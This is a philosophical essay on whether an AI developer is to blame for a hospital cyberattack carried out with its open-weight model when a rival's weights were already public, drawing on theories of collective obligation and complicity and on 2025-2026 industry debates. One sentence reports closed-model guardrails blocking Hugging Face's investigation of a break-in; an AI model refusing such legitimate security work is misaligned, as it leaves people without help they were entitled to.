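The proof assumes that people know the relevant facts and can see what the others do, but developers often can't. Suppose Ann has to choose before she knows what Ben has done, and she thinks he will produce cleanly with probability *p*. She can expect 100 + 200*p* livelihoods to survive if she produces cleanly and 200 − 100*p* if she pollutes, so producing cleanly saves more livelihoods in expectation only when *p* is above one third. If both owners reasonably put the chance lower, both will pollute, and neither violates Pinkert's requirement.

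He thinks this excuse is much weaker if they could have talked first, since people who care about the outcome would then have reached an agreement. A and B can at least make public offers to each other, even if they answer to different governments and no court could enforce a deal. Honest disagreement about the danger is a better excuse. If B tested its model carefully and had good reason to believe, mistakenly, that it was harmless, the two developers' failure doesn't necessarily mean that either is uncaring. B doesn't have this excuse if it avoided testing because it wanted to publish.

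Pinkert's example of a replacement excuse closely resembles A's. A rich warlord will buy a fixed number of weapons for child soldiers at almost any price, and if one dealer refuses to sell, another will. Pinkert doesn't think a dealer acts wrongly by offering weapons when the others are offering far more than the warlord wants, but does think she should be someone who would refuse if enough others did, and should let them know it. She could sign a contract not to sell that takes effect once a certain number of dealers have signed. Or she could decline to offer weapons, to show the others that she is willing to join them in denying the warlord any.

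A developer could copy the contract by announcing that it will withhold models above a certain level of danger for as long as named rivals do the same. The announcement would require little sacrifice, and A would soon find out whether B was interested. Refusing to publish shows A's willingness to cooperate more clearly but requires a greater sacrifice. Pinkert admits that he merely stipulates this duty to make one's willingness known, and that it can conflict with doing good when nobody else wants to cooperate.

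His account also places the fault in the developer's character, which is odd from the families' point of view. An unwilling developer's character is just as bad whether the attack kills fifty people or never happens. That may be enough to criticise A, but it doesn't explain why A should answer for these particular deaths.

### Failing together without acting together

Björnsson's account does connect the developers to the deaths. In his example, Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake and use a solvent on their boats that is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop. If the others won't stop, each of them is unable to save the fish alone, and so has no individual obligation to save them. Yet together they seem to be obligated to save the fish, and to be to blame if the fish die because they couldn't be bothered.

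Björnsson explains this by defining obligation in terms of concern. People are obliged to do something if caring as much as we can reasonably demand of them would ensure, in a normal way, that they do it. The definition applies to one person or to several. If all three women had cared enough, the fish would have lived. They are to blame if their lack of concern is an important part of the ordinary explanation of why the fish died.

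The polluters do not have to act as a team. If each stopped separately, only to avoid doing wrong herself, they would still save the fish, and they could share the obligation even if none of them knew that the others were polluting. This matters for rival developers, who seldom think of themselves as acting together. Francis, by contrast, bases accountability on whether people see themselves as participants in a collective action, though they need not coordinate.

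Some philosophers doubt that such a loose collection can have duties at all. Stephanie Collins argues that only groups able to make decisions can have them. A and B have no joint board, so on her view each would instead have its own duty to take steps towards a joint solution, or to say that it is willing. Björnsson, in *Group Duties Without Decision-Making Procedures*, thinks her argument needs more support, but he does not treat the group as an extra agent either. In *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (2019), he argues that the most promising accounts ground a group's obligations in demands on its individual members.

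His definition also identifies the members of the group better than Parfit's rule does. A fourth resident, Debra, uses no solvent, but she could add a harmless chemical that would change how the solvent kills the fish without saving any. She is not in the group, because her concern would not help to save the fish. The hospital technician could have saved the patients by repairing a network, not by keeping dangerous weights private, so he does not share the developers' obligation, though he may have one of his own.

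When the developers disagree about the danger, it is much less clear what we can reasonably demand of them. If B has good grounds for thinking its model is safe, it might release the weights even if it were as concerned as we could ask, and in that case A and B had no shared obligation to hold back. They did have that obligation if proper concern would have led B to run tests that changed its mind. A similar problem arises when the developers are under different governments. In Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations*, the activist's case for a collective obligation begins from what people can achieve together without too great a sacrifice. If B's government would punish it severely for withholding a model, withholding it might be too much to ask of B, and the group that could prevent the harm would have to include that government.

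Björnsson separates what the group owes from what each member owes. If each woman knows that the other two refuse to stop, and that stopping alone would make the fish die a little sooner, then none of them has any reason to stop, and each may even be obliged to carry on. They can still share the blame, because if all of them had cared, each would have expected the others to help. He therefore thinks that people in such situations generally have some obligation to show that they are willing to help, perhaps with an explicit offer or a modest first contribution. Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, whatever its motive, could serve as such a contribution if rivals took it as an invitation to do the same.

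### Once B's weights are public

Suppose B has now published its weights, nobody can recall them, and A has a comparable model ready to release. The accounts disagree about whether A may release it and what objections remain if A does.

| Account | May A publish? | What may still count against A |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's principle of 1984 | Not if it would have published without B | It belongs to the group that does the harm |
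| Parfit's later view | Yes, if the release does some good | Nothing about the pair; only how A handled its uncertainty |
| Nefsky | Yes, as far as this harm is concerned | Its restraint might have helped to achieve something else |
| Pinkert | Yes, if the release does more good than withholding | It would have published even if B had held back, or never showed that it was willing to cooperate |
| Björnsson | Yes, if holding back would achieve nothing | It shares the blame if its own lack of concern helps to explain the deaths |

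Only Parfit's original principle implies that the release itself is wrong. That verdict is hard to defend if the release would help hospitals and give attackers nothing new. A would have to withhold a useful model because of what it would have done in a situation that never arose. Parfit's change of mind doesn't prove the principle wrong, but Pinkert and Björnsson can explain most of the principle's appeal without accepting it. They can criticise a developer that was never going to hold back and still allow the release for the good it would do now.

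The permission also covers only what B has already made available. If A's model is easier to run or better at breaking into networks, some attacks still depend on its release, and A could prevent them by withholding it. Both developers might also still withhold the next generation of models. A may then have a reason to hold back this model as a signal, but the signal is worth sending only if B or another rival might respond to it.

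On both Pinkert's and Björnsson's accounts, how much A is to blame depends heavily on what A did before B published. If A offered to withhold its model provided B did the same, and B refused, it would be implausible to blame A for their failure to cooperate. Björnsson allows that a group can care too little as a whole even though one member cared enough. If A made no offer and had already fixed its release date, it would be much harder for A to say that B left it no choice.

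## Complicity in what the attacker does

The attacker used A's published weights to shut down a hospital network, but he could have used them to find flaws and report them, as security teams do. A could therefore argue, without appealing to B, that responsibility for the deaths lies with the person who freely chose to attack, whatever tools he had. If that is right, A doesn't need the replacement excuse, because it would be just as innocent if no other weights could have been used for the attack.

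### Whether the attacker's choice shields A

Lawyers call an act like the attacker's a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between someone's conduct and a later harm. On the traditional view, a second person's free and deliberate act breaks the moral connection between the first person's conduct and the harm. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) discusses this as the autonomy doctrine of Anglo-American criminal law. The view is appealing because a person with a gun, unlike the gun itself, decides whether to fire, and we expect him to answer for that decision.

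Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) keeps part of this view. If you go away for a month and leave your toddler locked in the house without food, you kill her. But if someone else poisons her and you fail to stop him, he is the killer, and at most you contributed to what he did. Nobody can kill or torture through another person, so the attacker, not A, killed the patients.

A may still be an accomplice. Suppose you pay a hitman to kill your enemy. The hitman is the killer, but you caused the death through him. He could have changed his mind after you paid him, but Gardner thinks this is causally no different from the wind changing after you throw a ball. You have to answer for contributing to his act. Gardner allows that if something abnormal intervenes, you may have contributed to a death without causing it. But a developer that has publicly warned about AI-enabled attacks can't easily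 call such an attack abnormal.

Blomberg goes further, using two cases based loosely on the television series *The Wire*. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, with an 80% chance of success. In the other, Stringer tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer expects, again with 80% probability, that Omar will take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be just as much to blame for the killing in both cases:

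1. We directly control only our own decisions and movements, such as bending a finger or speaking.
2. If someone is to blame for a movement because she meant it to cause a harm, and it causes that harm in roughly the way she foresaw, she is to blame for the harm too.
3. That is why Stringer is to blame for the death when he pulls the trigger.
4. He meets the same conditions when he speaks to Omar, so he is to blame for that killing as well.

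Omar, the attacker, is also fully to blame. The families can hold him fully responsible without blaming Stringer any less, because blame is not a fixed quantity that the two men have to divide.

One objection is that a person's choice is a more fragile link than a bullet. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a more robust connection. Blomberg replies that a serial killer who uses elaborate contraptions, any part of which could easily fail, is still responsible for the killing when one of them works.

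Step 2 assumes that luck can affect what we are responsible for, since Stringer doesn't control whether his bullet hits. Someone who rejects this will say that A is responsible only for its decision to publish. But she must also say that Stringer is responsible only for trying to kill Mouzone, even when the bullet hits, so she has no special reason to excuse people whose acts cause harm through somebody else.

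The argument is harder to apply to A because Stringer wanted Mouzone dead, whereas A did not want anyone to attack a hospital. Blomberg finds it plausible that people can be responsible, though not fully to blame, for wrongdoing they bring about through recklessness or negligence, but he doesn't argue for this at length. He does discuss a drunk driver who kills pedestrians. The driver is less to blame than a murderer because he was reckless rather than malicious, not because his fault lay in getting drunk some time before the crash. Likewise, A would be less to blame than Stringer because it did not want the attack, not because the attacker's choice came between the release and the attack.

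Blomberg also mentions people who post the identities of political activists online so that others will harass or attack them. They publish to everyone and needn't know who will act on the information. If they were indifferent to the harm rather than malicious, their conduct would look much like a reckless release of weights.

### The arms dealer's excuse

Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else will make the sale if he doesn't. Gardner grants that the dealer may have no effect on the number of weapons sold that year. But the dealer has to justify his own sales, not his competitors'. He can't treat the wrongs he commits by dealing as cancelled out by the wrongs he prevents his competitors from committing.

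The arms dealer can cite the sales he prevented only as a justification, and that requires him to have dealt in arms in order to prevent them. Gardner thinks the excuse sounds so lame because the dealer plainly had no such aim. A has the same problem in "Already public". Its release prevented the attacker's use of B's weights, but A didn't publish for that reason.

Not everyone will accept that a justification depends on motives. Suppose A published for profit, but the attacker would otherwise have used B's more destructive model and killed more people. Gardner would not let A claim credit for the lives saved. Others would judge the release and the motives separately, as Glover does, and say that the release turned out for the best although A's motives were bad. But this reply is little help to A in the ordinary case, where B's model was no more destructive and nobody was saved.

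Gardner also considers help that a wrongdoer doesn't need. If you lend a burglar tools and he uses them, you are complicit even though he could have got in without them. If he leaves them in the van, you only tried to help. So in "Already public", A is complicit, provided it had no justification, and B is not, because the attacker never used B's weights.

### Taking part, whatever difference it makes

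Gardner holds that an accomplice makes a difference by adding a wrong to which she contributed, even if a similar wrong would have happened without her. This difference is slight. *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of Kutz's book on complicity (2000), bases accountability mainly on what people intend to take part in rather than on what they cause. Kutz points out in a reply to Gardner that accomplices are a puzzle for anyone who thinks wrongdoing means making a difference, since the wrongs they help with would often have occurred anyway.

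Thousands of Allied airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and no single airman made a significant difference to the destruction. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, reports his view that they were still accountable because they intentionally took part in what the group did. An airman could not excuse himself by saying that another crew would have flown in his place. Kutz's view conflicts with two assumptions that the account says seem like common sense, that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it happened. In a large group, these assumptions can excuse everybody.

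That would defeat the replacement excuse for anyone who joined the attacker's plan, but A didn't join it. A public download doesn't make them partners, and A may never have heard of the attacker. Kutz recognises a similar gap with pollution, where people cause a harm through their separate actions, so the usual basis for his principle is missing. He treats helping with a wrong without aiming at it as a separate problem.

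His principle does cover people who work at A. He applies it to employment as well as to conspiracies, so an engineer who helped to release the model can't escape accountability by saying that A would have hired someone else to do her work. She shares accountability for whatever A is accountable for, but this doesn't settle whether A is accountable for the attack.

Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to people who knowingly participate in a harm, even if they neither intend it nor actually contribute to it. Even this version covers A only if publishing weights counts as participating in what a stranger later does with them, which is much broader than the ordinary meaning of "participating".

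### Complicity as a matter of degree

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold that someone is complicit if she knowingly contributes to another person's wrongdoing, even if her aims are quite different. They do not require participation. If you give money to a Scout who comes to your door, for example, you contribute to his troop's project without joining the troop.

In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, a wife wants drugs to keep her husband asleep while she sees her lover. A doctor who knows her plan prescribes them for a huge sum. He doesn't care whether she uses them, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but they think he is clearly complicit. A developer that profits from downloads could be just as indifferent to what the attacker does with his copy.

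How much someone is to blame then depends on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, combines them like this:

*CB* = (*RF* × *BF* × *CF*) + (*RF* × *SP*)

*CB* is blame for complicity. *BF* is how bad the main wrong is, *CF* is how much the helper contributed to it, and *SP* is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. *RF* is her responsibility for her own act. It is zero if she was forced to act, could not have known that she was contributing, or could not have known that what she contributed to was wrong. So a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame.

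A shares none of the attacker's purposes, so the second part of the sum is zero. The replacement excuse reduces *CF* in the first part, so if it halves A's contribution, it halves A's blame. The excuse would remove a smaller share of the blame from a developer that had hoped for such an attack, because the second part would stay the same however many rivals had published.

The most important component of *CF* here is what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They call a contribution definitely essential if the wrong could not be done in any way without it, and potentially essential if the wrong needs it in some realistic scenarios but not in others. For example, if a firing squad's four bullets hit a man's heart at the same moment, no single marksman makes a difference. But each would have made a difference if the other three guns had jammed, so each shot is potentially essential. The role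 of a backup assassin who never has to fire is also potentially essential.

Centrality measures how much of the risk depends on the contribution. To calculate it, we list the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and find what share of the total requires the contribution. The earlier example gives figures for A's centrality if we assume that A's release prevents no attack that B's would have led to.

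| What A could expect of B | Chance of an attack if A publishes | Chance if A holds back | Centrality of A's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's weights are already public | 10% | 9% | 0.1 |
| B is as likely as not to publish without A | 10% | 4.5% | 0.55 |
| B will publish only if A does | 10% | 0% | 1 |

Centrality is thus the marginal risk divided by the total risk. The availability of B's weights can make A's centrality small, but A would find it hard to show that it was zero, because B's model might have failed on this hospital's software and the attacker would then have needed A's.

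Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what people could reasonably have expected beforehand, not by what happened. On this view, B may be as much to blame as A, because B's weights were also potentially essential, even though the attacker never used them. This avoids the unfairness of making blame depend on which file a stranger downloaded. But it also means that A would be just as much to blame if no attack had happened, and the families may reasonably feel they have a complaint against A that they don't have against B.

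Here is how A might score on all the factors in "Already public". The scores are rough, and the ones for knowledge assume that A had tested its model for dangerous abilities.

| Factor | What it measures | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad the main wrong is | Very high, since the attack is deadly |
| Voluntariness | Whether A acted freely | High, since commercial pressure is not a gun to the head |
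| Knowledge of contribution | Whether A knew, or should have known, that it might help an attacker | High, though A didn't know which attacker |
| Knowledge of wrongness | Whether A knew, or should have known, that such an attack would be wrong | Full |
| Centrality | How much of the risk depends on A's release | Low, at 0.1 |
| Proximity | How few steps remain before the wrong | Fairly low, since the attacker must still strip the safeguards, find a flaw and decide to use it |
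| Irreversibility | Whether A's act locks in what follows | Mixed, since A can't recall the weights but the attacker can still change his mind |
| Timing | Whether A acts before or after the wrong | Before, so its release can help to bring the attack about |
| Planning role | Whether A helps to make the plan or carries it out | None |
| Responsiveness | Whether A adjusts to what the attacker does | None |
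| Shared purpose | Whether A wants what the attacker wants | None |

The summary doesn't specify how to combine the components of *CF*. We can't multiply them, because A had no role in planning, so its whole contribution would come out as zero. The formula therefore can't produce an exact figure for A's blame and is more useful for comparisons. A is less to blame than a developer that built a tool to the attacker's order, and more to blame than one that could not have known what its model could do.

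Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity is sometimes the right choice on balance. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord so that other people don't starve. In their view, this help is still an evil, though a lesser one, even if the agency has good intentions. If A's release protected enough hospitals, A might have been right to publish, but it would still owe the families an account of the help it gave the attacker.

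### What A has to know

The doctor knew exactly what his patient intended. The gun trader in an example from Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021) also knows that her customer wants a gun to kill somebody. She doesn't particularly want the victim to die, but she sells him the gun, and he commits the murder. She could have avoided her part in it by refusing one customer.

A doesn't know who the attacker is or whom he will attack, and it can't publish the model without making it available to him. But it may know a lot about its users as a group. Suppose a million people download the model, and each independently has a one in 500,000 chance of using it in a deadly attack. Any one of them is almost certainly harmless, but the chance that at least one will attack is 1 − (1 − 1/500,000)^1,000,000, or about 86%. So A can be nearly as sure as the gun trader that it is helping a killer,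 even though it can't identify him.

For Lepora and Goodin, this is probably enough for complicity. They require only that someone knew, or could and should have known, that her act could contribute to a wrong. That seems to make a kitchen knife maker complicit in stabbings. They can reply that the maker contributes very little to any particular stabbing, and that the benefits of knives easily justify making them. A would need a similar defence, showing that its model's benefits outweigh the help it gives attackers.

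"Should have known" matters because a developer could otherwise protect itself by not looking. Lepora and Goodin apply it to things that someone could have found out and should have taken the time and effort to find out. A developer can therefore plead ignorance of a danger if it tested the model as well as anyone could and found nothing, but not if it skipped the safety tests that would have revealed the danger. If the tests showed that the model could break into hospital networks and the developer published it anyway, the developer is much closer to the gun trader.

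The same standard applies to what A knew about B. If A learned only after the attack that B's weights would have worked just as well, it can't cite them to reduce its blame, because it had no reason to rely on them when it published. Gardner reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that people can justify themselves only by facts that figured in their reasoning.

A developer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to answer to the victims' families. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to shrug it off as bad luck. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm they caused if they had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything the duty required. They must explain what they did and acknowledge their part in the harm, but they don't have to accept blame.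 This applies to A only if A caused the deaths, which defenders of the autonomy doctrine would deny. If A does have to answer for the deaths, pointing out that B had published too is a poor explanation unless B's release was part of why A went ahead.

### Authors and their users

The view that the attacker's choice shields A has a counterpart in open-source software, where by tradition people who publish code are not responsible for what others do with it. The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, defends a qualified version in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). In his view, a site owner who uses Drupal to commit fraud is responsible for it, and the project is not responsible merely because its code was used. But the project is responsible for what it controls. For example, when someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team keeps it secret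 until a fix is ready, so that site owners have a fair chance to protect themselves. Some open-source maintainers also say that they would be responsible for building something harmful overall, and that they avoid such work.

The same principle can be used against A. A developer controls how it trains and tests a model, and whether and how to release it. Drupal's founder accepts in *Responsibility follows control* that nobody may have any real control over a very dangerous model once its weights are public. Drupal can issue a fix after releasing its code, and honest site owners will want to install it. But an attacker has no reason to install an update that makes A's model less useful to him.

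But what A has to control matters a great deal. In "Already public", A controlled its own release but not whether the hospital would be attacked. *Responsibility follows control* treats control as important because it shows who could still have changed the outcome, and by that standard B's weights do excuse A. But the same standard would excuse both developers in "Both used", although together they could have saved the patients, so control over one's own release is the better test.

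The essay gives replacement a clearer role in law. It proposes that a government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country or website. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was dangerous enough to meet the first condition. B's weights could mean that neither condition is met. That is a good argument against a ban, but a developer can still act badly by releasing a model when a ban would be pointless.

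### What B's weights can do for A

| View | What B's weights can do for A | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's choice shields A | Nothing, because A is already cleared | Help A if this view is mistaken |
| Gardner | Justify the release, if A published to prevent a worse use of them | Cancel A's own contribution |
| Blomberg | Suggest that A was not indifferent to the patients, if A had checked them first | Break the link between A's release and the attack |
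| Kutz | Little, because A never joined the attack | Excuse anyone who did join it |
| Lepora and Goodin | Reduce A's blame by making its release less central | Clear A if its release still had a realistic chance of mattering |
| *Responsibility follows control* | Show that A could not have changed the outcome | Show that A did not control its own release |

Lepora and Goodin's account fits A's case best, because A knowingly helped people whose plans it never joined. On their account, how much the excuse counts depends on what A knew about B's model when it published. If A had run both models on the same hacking tasks and found that B's did just as well, it could reasonably have expected its own release to add little. If A had only read B's press release, it would have had much less reason to expect that.

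## Refusing to take part, and releasing to keep out something worse

Suppose A has run both models on the same hacking tasks and knows that the attacker could do just as much damage with B's weights. One view is that A should still refuse to publish, because nobody should help with such attacks even if they will happen anyway. The opposite view is that A may publish if its weights would keep attackers from using something worse.

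### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of refusal in 1973, and the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reprints a short version. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

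Glover's scientist would achieve nothing by refusing, but George would make things worse, because the research would go faster and his family would stay poor. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would therefore tell him to take the job.

One of Williams's two objections is that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what others do, according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). This follows from the doctrine of negative responsibility, which holds that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. Under this doctrine, George would be responsible for the other chemist's zeal if he refused. Similarly, if A withheld its weights and the attacker killed more people with B's, A would be responsible for the extra deaths. Williams would say that those deaths are mainly the attacker's doing.

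Williams puts more emphasis on his other objection, that a utilitarian can't keep her integrity. He uses "integrity" to mean, roughly, that a person's actions come from the projects and commitments she cares about most, not that she is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to see how moral theory could avoid alienating people from these. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one such commitment, but utilitarians count it as one more feeling to weigh against his salary and the other candidate's zeal. If George has to abandon it whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results, his life is no longer really his own.

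Williams didn't think integrity always comes first. In his companion case, which Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* summarises, a traveller called Jim can either shoot one captive himself or let a man called Pedro shoot twenty. Williams supposed that Jim should probably shoot. He disliked the idea that this is obvious, as if it didn't matter that Jim would be the killer.

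It is hard to say what integrity would mean for a company. A can rewrite its mission statement at a board meeting without anyone feeling alienated by the change. Its engineers, however, do have commitments of the kind Williams had in mind. One who joined A to protect hospitals might be unable to bring herself to help release a tool for attacking them, and might resign even if A could replace her within a week. Integrity gives A much less reason to withhold the weights than it gives her to leave.

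Integrity can also be a reason to publish. Another engineer might have devoted her life to free software and feel just as alienated if A kept its weights private. Williams's argument applies to her commitment as well as George's. To conclude that A should refuse, we need a reason to think there is something wrong with publishing regardless of what the people at A care about.

### Let it come, but not through me

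Glover discusses a principle that would supply such a reason, and names it after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. On the Solzhenitsyn principle, A shouldn't be the one who brings about the evil, even if it will come about anyway. Unlike integrity, the principle applies to everyone. Under it, George shouldn't take the job even if he has no feelings about chemical weapons, and the engineer who believes in free software shouldn't help with the release.

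The principle is clearest when somebody does evil herself. A person who repeats a lie has lied, even if others would have repeated it. But A doesn't attack the hospital, so the principle applies to A only if it also covers helping. If it covers all help, it forbids selling kitchen knives, since some are used in attacks. Its defenders could limit it to help that is likely to contribute to something very bad, which would include releasing a model that A's own tests showed could break into hospital networks. They would then have to say how likely and how bad the outcome must be, and a developer could dispute both.

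Critics call refusals of this kind moral self-indulgence because the patients die whether or not A publishes, and refusing only lets A avoid having contributed to their deaths. If B's weights are more destructive than A's, more people die because A refused.

Williams replied in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) by separating concern for other people from concern for oneself as a person who cares about them. Only the second is self-indulgent. George might refuse because he is horrified by what nerve gas does to people, without thinking about his own virtue. One test is whether somebody would still refuse if nobody would ever find out. A developer that withheld its model and then advertised its restraint to customers would be more open to the charge of self-indulgence than one that accepted the lost sales without publicizing its decision.

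This reply answers the objection to the refuser's motives, but the people harmed by the refusal may not care about motives. The charge is more serious the more the refusal harms them. If B's weights are just as dangerous as A's, no patient dies because A refuses. Hospitals do lose whatever A's model would have done for them that B's can't, and A would have to weigh that loss. But it is odd to accuse a company of self-indulgence when it mostly gives up its own profits.

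The charge is much stronger if A could save lives by publishing. A defender of refusal can then treat the Solzhenitsyn principle as a strong reason that saving enough lives could outweigh, as Williams does with Jim's reluctance to shoot. Someone who held the principle absolutely would have to refuse however many people died as a result. Glover, who prefers to judge by consequences, rejects such absolute prohibitions. The weaker version seems better because it explains why George's refusal is admirable without committing him to refuse if the other candidate were about to start a war.

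### When the substitute is worse

The older chemist also argues that George should take the job because a more dangerous man would otherwise get it. A developer can similarly argue that its release displaces something worse. This argument differs from a replacement excuse, which requires B's weights to be comparable to A's. A can't use both arguments about the same attack, because displacing B's weights saves lives only if they would have led to more deaths, in which case they weren't comparable.

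If the displacement argument succeeds, A doesn't need an excuse, because preventing the greater harm justifies the release. For that, three things have to be true:

1. B's weights are worse for potential victims, such as the patients. It isn't enough that their success would be worse for A's business.
2. A's release reduces the use of B's weights.
3. No less dangerous option would do as well, such as giving the model to selected security teams or persuading B to hold back.

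Gardner would add that A is justified only if A published in order to keep B's weights out, because he thinks people can't justify an act by benefits they weren't aiming at.

George's case easily meets the first two conditions. The laboratory has one vacancy, and if he fills it, the zealous candidate has to go elsewhere. MacAskill's argument about careers also relies on a limited number of posts. The third condition is less certain, because the older chemist might find someone who is neither horrified by the work nor zealous about it.

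Releasing model weights doesn't by itself block another release the way taking a job keeps out another candidate. If developers A and B both publish, B's files stay online however many people download A's. To justify its release as keeping out something worse, A therefore has to show that attackers would choose its weights over B's, or that its release would lead B to publish less.

### American models and Chinese models

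Developers argue that their open models keep out worse ones, but by "worse" they usually mean something that has little to do with attacks on hospitals.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) noted that DeepSeek's success had raised fears of Chinese open models dominating the world market. Semafor quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI says it expects the country with the most widely adopted models to shape the standards that others follow. It hopes that powerful open weights will lead "swing states" to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI", and describes AI models as a form of soft power.

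This is a displacement argument, and it might be a good one. If a government builds its public services on an American model rather than a Chinese one, the Chinese model loses a user. That might matter a great deal if the Chinese model censors its answers or if the supplier later uses its position as leverage. But OpenAI doesn't mention attackers in this argument. Persuading a ministry in a swing state to change models doesn't protect hospital patients, because the ministry was never going to attack a hospital.

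Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to keep out a different danger, a future in which a few institutions control the most capable systems. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he describes a balance of power as the foundation of safety and finds it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI can be safe only in very few hands. The future he fears could harm far more people than any single attack, so his argument deserves an answer even from someone who would blame A for the patients' deaths. But it also has to meet the third condition, and a developer might spread power almost as well by publishing a model that is less useful to attackers.

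Zuckerberg also writes in his essay that America should aim to have the best open models in the world, and that restricting access to foreign ones isn't an effective solution (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). This makes it hard to use his essay to show that American weights would reduce misuse. If foreign models stay available, an attacker can still use them, even if American ones are better.

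Meta stands to gain from the policies he recommends. *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, says that flexible rules for open models would give the company an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. His argument could still be right, but a developer's word is weak evidence that its own product is the safer one. Meta has promised some outside scrutiny. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them.

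### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes how the industry responded to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that approached the performance of the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

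Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, increase competition and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. They also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

The signatories address misuse separately. They concede that open weights carry distinct risks, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, while a few closed models would be single points of failure. They are justifying release on the grounds that open models do enough good to outweigh the harm. This is not a displacement argument, because it doesn't depend on attackers giving up more dangerous weights.

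Dario Amodei replied on 27 July on the website of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and didn't sign the letter. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter for this worry whether such models are open, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only an army and a security ministry can use. He also worries that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and thinks that open-weight models, wherever they come from, may carry more risk of this than closed ones.

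He doesn't think barring American companies from using Chinese models would reduce misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The same point counts against OpenAI's version of displacement. If forcing law-abiding companies to give up Chinese weights wouldn't stop attackers, persuading those companies to choose American weights wouldn't either.

Amodei also denied that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories' argument is more convincing for software, because a hospital can sometimes install a fix within hours of finding a flaw. So even if B has published both kinds of model, A might have a good case for publishing one that finds software flaws but a bad case for publishing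 one that helps design viruses.

Some of Amodei's proposals would be alternatives to displacement. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of somebody else's. Both measures are meant to slow rival models' development, so fewer dangerous weights might reach the public and there would be less for A to displace. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says these would have to be global to work. A could reasonably reply that it can't take these steps itself, as a government can, but it could still support them instead of treating B's next release as inevitable.

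Amodei's critics have accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. He accepts that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Both sides have money at stake, which is a reason to judge their claims about misuse by evidence about attackers.

The two sides' arguments can be combined in A's favour. A law-abiding hospital may be unable to use Chinese weights, because of a ban or because it fears a hidden flaw, but an attacker can still use them. If B's weights are Chinese and already public, A's release could therefore help the hospital much more than the attacker. A would still have to show that giving the hospital controlled access wouldn't work as well. Controlled access can fall short. For example, the guardrails on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in.

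### Whether safer weights would reduce misuse

Suppose A's weights really are safer than B's. Imagine 100 would-be attackers, each with a 10% chance of carrying out a deadly attack using B's weights and a 4% chance using A's. If A publishes nothing, we should expect ten deadly attacks. The table shows what could happen if A publishes.

| Response to A's release | Expected deadly attacks |
|---|---|
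| 50 attackers use A's weights instead of B's | 7 |
| 10 attackers use A's weights instead of B's | 9.4 |
| 10 attackers try A's weights first, then B's if they fail | 10.4 |
| 10 attackers use A's weights instead of B's, and 20 new attackers use A's | 10.2 |
| Nobody switches, and 20 new attackers use A's weights | 10.8 |

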